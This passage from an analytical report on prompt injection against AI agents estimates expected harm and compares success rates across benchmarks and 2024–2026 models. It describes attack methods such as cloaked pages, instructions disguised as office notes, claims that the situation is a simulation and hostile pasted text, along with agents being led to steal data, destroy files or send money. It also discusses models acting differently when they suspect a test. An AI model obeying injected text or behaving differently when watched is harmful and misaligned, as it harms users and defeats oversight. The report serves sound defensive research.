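But those searches would miss the most capable attackers. Common Crawl doesn't contain private email, work chats or most social media. A website can also show an injection only to certain AI agents and give the archive's crawler a harmless page. And a search for known phrases can't find an instruction worded like a routine office note, the kind of text that got past many filters in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. The evidence therefore supports a low estimate of injection by ordinary site owners, but provides very little information about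 targeted attacks.

Attackers can also split a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless. The competition allowed the agent only one turn, so its rates don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation. Other tests suggest that attacks work better when they look harmless. *AutoDojo*'s attacks, for example, got past filters most easily when they could pass for items on an open-ended to-do list.

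Longer attacks can fail at more points, as WASP showed, but that protection is disappearing as agents become more capable. In Liao and colleagues' later runs, Claude Opus 4.6 finished every attack it started.

An attacker can also aim the same text at very many people, so even a low success rate might produce victims. The expected number of victims is the success rate multiplied by the number of people targeted.

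### A thousand exposures

Suppose an agent obeys 0.2% of the attacks it reads, close to the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 in the bug bounty. If agents read 1,000 attacks and each outcome is independent of the others:

*expected number of hijacks = 1,000 × 0.002 = 2*

*chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,000 = 86%*

A company could reasonably find a 0.2% rate reassuring and an 86% chance of a hijack alarming, though both describe the same agent.

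The sum counts attacks, and few web pages contain one. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, or about one page in 124,000. If a company's agents read a million such pages a day, they would encounter about eight injected pages daily and take four months to reach 1,000. Nearly all of these would contain pranks, promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. At most ten of the 1.2 billion pages tried to steal data. At that rate, the agents would encounter one about every four months and take more than 300 years to reach 1,000.

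That calculation understates the risk for most agents, because the search missed injections with unusual wording and agents don't read pages at random. Email is the bigger problem, because a sender can choose the recipient and send as many messages as the mail system accepts. The number of attacks on an office worker's mailbox depends on whether someone wants what is in it.

The assumption of independence changes the result even more. Thousands of people use the same product with the same model, so a text that fools one agent will probably fool many others. The next table keeps the 0.2% rate and varies only how the failures are related:

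| 1,000 exposures | Expected hijacks | Chance of at least one | Average number if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 | 86% | 2.3 |
| 20 attacks, each sent to 50 agents that react identically | 2 | 3.9% | 51 |
| One attack, sent to 1,000 agents that react identically | 2 | 0.2% | 1,000 |

The expected number stays at two, but the risk changes from frequent small incidents to a rare large one. Real agents fall between these cases, since the same attack on the same model doesn't always work twice. Using models from several developers would probably give only limited protection, because the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition often worked on the other models too.

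The figures in all three rows also hold only if the attacker picks texts that work no better than those in the test. An attacker who has practised will pick texts that work better than average. If a text works half the time, two exposures give a 75% chance of at least one hijack, and 1,000 exposures should produce about 500.

Finally, a hijack can mean almost anything, from an email marked as read to a stolen password. A fuller estimate would multiply three quantities:

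*expected harm = attacks read × chance that the agent obeys × average harm when it does*

The expected loss from prompt injection is the number of exposures multiplied by the attack success rate and the average loss per successful attack. With invented figures, 1,000 exposures at a 0.2% success rate and an average loss of US$50 give an expected loss of US$100. A single exposure at the same rate gives an expected loss of US$10,000 if a successful attack would lose the company US$5 million. The success rate is therefore only one of three figures needed. The loss per successful attack depends heavily on the permissions the user chooses, and the number of exposures is mostly unknown outside the public web.

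### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Many injection tests have giveaways, such as a tidy mailbox, an invented company and a suspicious instruction in the only unusual message.

None of the injection tests discussed above measured how much this suspicion changes the attack success rate, and it is unclear whether it raises or lowers it. A model that thinks its developer is watching might be more careful than it would be with a real mailbox, which would make the published rate too low. It might also conclude that the mailbox is fake and that obeying the injected instructions would hurt nobody, which would make the rate too high.

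Some indirect evidence supports the second possibility. The most widely successful template in Dziemian and colleagues' competition told the model that the situation was a simulation. But the attacker supplied that idea, so the result doesn't show what a model does when it becomes suspicious by itself. Coding scenarios built from real transcripts also had the lowest attack success rate of the three surfaces, as one would expect if artificial settings made models careless, but those scenarios differed from the others in many ways.

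Suspicion of a test is also hard to separate from suspicion of an attack. An agent that refuses an order to forward a contract, remarking that it could be a test, might well refuse a real attacker for the same reason. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't would be misleading, because the clumsiest attacks would probably prompt the most remarks. The comparison would also miss suspicions that the model never wrote down. Relying on what models write may get harder too. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026).

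A better experiment would keep the attack and the user task the same and vary only how real the setting looks. One group of runs could use eight invented emails, and another could use a copy of a volunteer's mailbox with years of ordinary correspondence. The larger mailbox might also distract the agent or hide the attack, so the researchers would have to check that the agent had read the planted email in both groups. LivePI's live accounts and working payments provide some of this realism, but Zhao and colleagues had no matching artificial version to compare it with.

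## Success rates for successive models, 2024 to November 2026

No test stayed the same from 2024 to late 2026, so no single set of results tracks agents' susceptibility over the whole period. AgentDojo's standard injected note succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of scenarios in 2024, and a 2026 benchmark gives a success rate of 1.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but the two tests used different attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts. Only a few short series ran the same test on several models, and most of these come from Anthropic's system cards.

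Anthropic's four classes of model are, from least to most capable, Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Mythos is the same model as Fable with more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### Why Gray Swan's new benchmark replaced ART

Anthropic retired ART because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. A test can't show which of two models is more resistant if both resist nearly every attack.

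Gray Swan built the replacement with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. It began as a competition with 28 new scenarios in coding, tool calls and computer use. Participants had to cause harm that the user couldn't undo, such as stealing private data, destroying files or sending money. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. It replays these on each new model and estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

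The benchmark is therefore a fixed attack suite. There are about 40 attacks per scenario, and the imagined attacker presumably draws 15 of them without learning from the failures. These are the results in the July card for Opus 5, with Fable 5's rate added from The Decoder:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
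| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than attackers achieved against Opus 5 with 15 attempts. Sol, OpenAI's best model, had hardly improved on GPT-5.5, and the other two versions of GPT-5.6 did much worse.

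As in the bug bounty, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while other companies' models may have had theirs, which would have given those models an advantage. Claude had an advantage too, because participants in the competition had attacked some models directly, and models tend to do worse against attacks tailored to them. Anthropic says Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable for this reason.

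The next card, for Fable 5.1, uses a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic stopped reporting results for models that participants had targeted, which made more of the attacks usable.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

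Most other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in the older card to 4.8% in the later test, although the model was the same. Fable 5.1's rate in the later test was 1.0%, almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing that 1.0% with the older card's 2.0% would make it seem that the risk had only halved.

Fable 5.1 was still vulnerable mainly on desktops, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time. The rate was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with tool calls.

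The results in this card are harder to interpret because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on the classifiers that detect dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When one is triggered, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the Gray Swan benchmark. The switch made no visible difference there, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs on the older model and four in 5,471 on Fable 5.1 itself, but it completely changed the result of the coding test.

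### Coding: a new attacker, then a different model answering

In Anthropic's coding tests with thinking and without safeguards, Shade succeeded in 0.0% of attempts against Opus 4.6 in the February 2026 card and 7.03% against Opus 4.8 in the July card. Anthropic had switched to the stronger version of Shade in between, so the two figures don't show that Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 did do worse than Opus 4.7 on several tests that Anthropic ran on both, so there was some decline.

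The July card allows a proper comparison, because all four models faced the same attacker in the same 40 scenarios:

| Model, with thinking | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, with injection classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% |

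Opus 5 was clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8. The other differences are small, given that the successful attacks on each model came from a limited number of scenarios.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gives results for this attacker and for a newer one that Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The middle column is the share of valid responses in the first test that came from Opus 4.8:

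| Model, with thinking, no injection classifiers | July's attacker: attempts | Answered by Opus 4.8 | Newer attacker: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 57% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 95% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 99% | 86.87% |

Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 0.45% in July, but Fable 5, the same model, later had a rate of 9.70%. The rate rose because the classifiers for hacking requests flagged almost every coding scenario and passed the work to Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. When Fable 5.1 responded without this handoff, none of 369 attacks succeeded. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

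With the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests and accounted for every successful attack, so it must have obeyed the injected instructions in nearly 90% of the requests it answered (56.87 ÷ 64). Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and obeyed none of the attacks. This result may overstate its resistance, because classifiers determined which attacks reached it, and those they let through may have been less dangerous or less effective. Opus 5 and Fable 5 obeyed some attacks themselves.

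Injection classifiers reduced the newer attacker's success rate to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and 18.21% for Opus 5. They did little against repeated attempts, since at least one of 200 still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and in all 40 for Opus 5. Anthropic regards this attacker as a stress test, not a forecast, but will use it as its main coding test from now on. The series of results therefore starts again, with success rates as high as 91%.

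### Desktops: improvement, with a correction

These are Shade's rates in the 14 desktop scenarios, with thinking and without injection classifiers:

| Model | July card | Fable 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14 scenarios) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 2.25% (4) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.50% (6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.18% (1) |
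| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.07% (2) |

Opus 5's two rates come from 15 and 5 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, and in each case all the successes were in one scenario. Fable 5.1 had two successes in two scenarios, so it does better than Opus 5 when measured by attempts but worse when measured by scenarios. Anthropic treats the difference between the two models as noise, but the improvement since Opus 4.8 is too large to be noise.

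The later card also corrects an error in earlier evaluations, where Gray Swan had labelled some runs of the Claude 5 models "without thinking" although a changed default setting had left thinking on. Opus 5's desktop rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% after the correction, in four scenarios instead of one. The corrected figures suggest that turning off thinking makes Opus 5 considerably more susceptible, whereas the July figures had suggested no increase.

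### Browsers: the most capable model was among the weakest

For browsers, the July card covers the 129 environments with attacks developed against Opus 4.7, and the Fable 5.1 card covers 110. The table gives attempt-level rates with thinking and without injection safeguards, followed by the number of environments in which an attack succeeded:

| Model | 129 environments | 110 environments |
|---|---|---|
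| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (later) | 29.7% (71) | 6.04% (18) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 2.09% (7) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 2.64% (10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9) | 0.28% (2) |

Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 below its recent Opus and Mythos models in capability, yet attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also did worse than Sonnet 5, although it was newer. Sonnet 5's predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, had an attack success rate of 50.7%, so the Sonnet class went from most susceptible to least susceptible in one generation.

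Mythos 5's results are the clearest example of why one test is not enough. Anthropic announced the model with the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and in July it was still second only to Opus 5 there. But in the browser test it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8, whose high attack success rate may be partly due to its close relationship to Opus 4.7.

The fall from 29.7% to 6.04% isn't evidence that the model itself became more resistant, since the underlying model was the same. Suppose the 110 environments are what remained after Anthropic dropped 19 of the 129. Even if attacks on Mythos 5 had succeeded in all 19, they would also have succeeded in 52 of the remaining 110, whereas attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in only 18. Removing environments therefore can't explain the whole drop. The blocking classifiers, which were now on, may explain the rest.

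Those classifiers also worsened Fable 5.1's results. Of the 29 successful attacks counted against it, 20 succeeded against Opus 4.8 after a handover, although Opus 4.8 answered in only 11% of attempts.

With auto mode on, almost no attacks succeeded against any of these models. One worked on Opus 4.8 in July, and one worked on Fable 5 in the later test, again after Opus 4.8 had taken over. This is good for customers, but the test with auto mode can no longer show which model resists attacks better, the same problem that ended ART.

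### Opus 5.5 and a weakness outside every series

On 22 September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

But the card also discloses that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that office workers often paste in a supplier's proposal or a customer's complaint and ask for a reply. The pasted text is part of the user's message, so it has no label showing that an outsider wrote it. OpenClaw's group chats had the same weakness in LivePI, but the harness caused it.

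Anthropic describes the behaviour as a regression from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Digital Matters looked for a figure and found none, so it is unclear how large the regression is. Developers can reduce the risk by marking pasted text in user messages, as described in a section of Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*.

Tests that plant attacks only in tool results or on the screen can't detect a weakness to attacks in text that the user pastes in. Attack success rates could keep falling in all of Anthropic's series while attacks in pasted emails succeed more often.

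Haiku 5.5 followed in October. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of attacks on desktops.

### What GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% measures

OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol scored 99.99% for keeping to its instructions when a user's message conflicts with them, and 97.13% for resisting instructions hidden in outside content. Luna scored 95.80% on the second measure. Cross took the indirect injection scores from an analysis of OpenAI's system card by CellCog, a blog about AI research.

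If the score is the share of attacks that failed, 2.87% of attacks succeeded against Sol and 4.20% against Luna. Cross describes attacks as getting through the 2.86-percentage-point gap between Sol's two scores. That gap is close to the attack success rate only because Sol's direct score is close to 100%. If a model scored 90% on both, there would be no gap, but one in ten attacks would succeed.

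The 97.13% result is a decline from GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.000 if it continues the earlier connectors test, but an improvement on Sol's 0.910 if it continues the function-calls test.

### FrontierBreach: 22 models in office work

PromptArmor, which sells security services to businesses that use AI, published *FrontierBreach* in November 2026. It covers many more developers. PromptArmor argues that older benchmarks understate the risk because their tasks are too simple and their attacks no longer work on the latest models.

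PromptArmor based its test on GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI published to measure how well AI does office work. A program adds attacks modelled on methods that PromptArmor's researchers have found in real systems. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, planting ransomware and tampering with systems. Fixed rules, rather than a model judge, decide whether an attack succeeded. Every model ran at medium effort, a setting that limits how much reasoning the model does.

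Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases on average across the first 21 models. PromptArmor later added Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the lowest rate of all. Here are the developers with more than one generation in the test, with the published 95% margins of error:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 22.4% ± 5.9 | Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3% ± 2.9; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4% ± 2.2 |
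| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% ± 6.7 | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 10.0% ± 4.2 | Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% ± 6.9 | Muse Wonder: 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling: 39.0% ± 6.9 | Inkling 2 Small: 30.0% ± 6.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% ± 6.8 | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% ± 6.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% ± 4.0 | Grok 4.7: 33.3% ± 6.7 |
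| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% ± 6.9 | GLM-5.3: 37.1% ± 6.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% ± 6.6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% ± 7.1 |

Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI improved by far more than the margins of error, although some of these pairs compare models of different sizes. Moonshot's newer model did clearly worse than its predecessor. The differences in the other four rows are zero or could be due to chance. The margins are also too wide to separate Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, or GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, or to reliably order the ten models between 30.0% and 39.0%. FrontierBreach doesn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models.

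PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which could mean two things. All the published rates are multiples of 1/210, so each is probably based on 210 results. If these are 210 cases in which the attacker had five tries, Fable 5.2's 10.0% is a rate per scenario, and the rate per attempt could be as low as 2.1%. If they are 42 cases with five runs each, the 10.0% is already a rate per attempt, but the margins of error are too narrow because they treat repeated runs as independent. If runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.3, as in Anthropic's browser test, the margin would grow from 4.2 points to about 6.

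### Why PromptArmor's rates differ from Anthropic's

Opus 5 appears in more of these tests than any other model. Its published rates with thinking, or at medium effort in PromptArmor's case, run from zero to 91%:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, with auto mode | Attempts | 0% |
| Coding, July's Shade | Attempts | 0.56% |
| Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
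| Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | Success within 15 attempts | 4.8% |
| FrontierBreach | Cases or runs, with k=5 | 10.0% |
| Coding, newer Shade | Attempts | 90.93% |

FrontierBreach's 10.0% isn't especially high among these results. Several features of the test could raise it above most of Anthropic's figures. The attacks were new to the models, so developers had less chance to train against them. The tasks are long and involve a lot of material in which an attack can look normal. Opus 5 was also allowed less reasoning than in Anthropic's browser tests, which ran at high effort in the later card.

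PromptArmor and Anthropic also have opposing commercial interests. PromptArmor benefits if companies believe that even the best models are unsafe, and it advertises FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. A firm that searches for attacks until some succeed against each model will publish rates above zero for every model. This is a legitimate way to find weaknesses, but the absolute rates are then a poor estimate of how often an ordinary attack would succeed. Anthropic benefits from low rates, though it also published the 90.93% figure.

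All 22 models faced the same cases, so the comparison between them is harder to bias than the individual success rates. The comparison could still be unfair if PromptArmor refined its attacks on some models more than on others.

### ENT-IPI Bench: a stricter definition of failure

The security company Alice tests agents in office roles such as finance, legal work and customer support. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) describes 147 scenarios, and every model runs each one three times. A jury of eight models scores each run for security from 0 to 10. A model fails a scenario if any run scores below 7.

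In May 2026, eight models failed 75% of the scenarios on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 58%. Alice later retested newer versions of some of them on the same scenarios:

| Model in the retest | Scenarios failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 62% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 65% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 70% |

The article's text gives Opus 4.8's rate as 17%, but its table lists 35 failures, which would be about 24%. The other rates in the table imply about 143 scenarios rather than 147, so a few may be missing from the results.

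Scoring each scenario by its worst of three runs raises the failure rates considerably. If runs were independent, an agent that failed 37% of single runs would fail 75% of scenarios (1 − 0.63³), and Opus 4.8's 24% would correspond to about 9% of single runs. The definition of failure is also broad. In the sample scenario, a memo from the other side in a deal falsely claims that a legal privilege no longer applies, and the agent fails if its summary includes confidential legal analysis. Acting on a false claim is a different mistake from obeying a command and may call for different training.

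Like PromptArmor, Alice has a commercial interest in its results. It works with model developers to fix the weaknesses its tests find. If any developer trained its models on similar scenarios before the retest, part of the improvement may not carry over to other attacks.

### Why the series can't be joined

At first sight, the two versions of Gray Swan's benchmark can be linked through the models tested on both, as economists link an old price index to a new one through the goods that appear in both. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.4 times as high on the new version as on the old, and Fable 5's was 2.3 times as high. If a similar ratio held for Fable 5.1, its rate of 1.0% on the new version would correspond to about 0.4% on the old one.

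The coding series cannot be linked this way because changing the attacker did not multiply every model's rate by the same factor. Replacing July's Shade with the newer version multiplied Sonnet 5's attack success rate by about 65, Opus 5's by 34 and Fable 5's by nine. The order of the models also changed. Opus 5 had a much lower rate than Fable 5 against July's Shade but a slightly higher one against the newer version.

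Nobody can say whether the best agents of November 2026 are ten times or a hundred times harder to hijack than those of 2024. Retesting the older models would only partly help, because companies have withdrawn some of them and attackers developed many of the new attacks by practicing on them.

### The trend, the gap between developers and open-weight models

Within a single test, a newer model usually resists better than its predecessor in the same class. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on all four of Anthropic's tests in July, and Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on all of them in the next card. PromptArmor's results show the same pattern for most developers. Exceptions include GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Opus 5.5 in its handling of pasted text. Greater capability doesn't reliably predict resistance either, since Sonnet 5 led the coding and browser tests ahead of more capable models. Attackers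 have also improved, and the success rate of the best available attack has sometimes risen even as the models got better.

In mid-2026, Claude models were more resistant than OpenAI's on three tests run by different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was ten times Opus 5's on Gray Swan's July benchmark and about three times on FrontierBreach. On ENT-IPI Bench, GPT-5.6's rate was 1.6 times that of Opus 4.8. The ranking at the end of the year is much less certain. On FrontierBreach, both Gemini 4 models were more resistant than Fable 5.2, and there was no clear difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. But this is only one company's test, and its margins of error for the leading models are wide compared with the gaps between them.

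Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the leaders but not behind every closed model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai generally release their models' weights, and their rates on FrontierBreach ranged from 31.4% to 51.4%. Kimi K3, the best of them, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ENT-IPI Bench. Grok 4.5, a closed model, had the highest rate on FrontierBreach. People who run an open-weight model themselves have to supply their own safeguards, and an attacker can practise on an exact copy of the model without anyone noticing. None of these series measures how much these two factors add to the risk.
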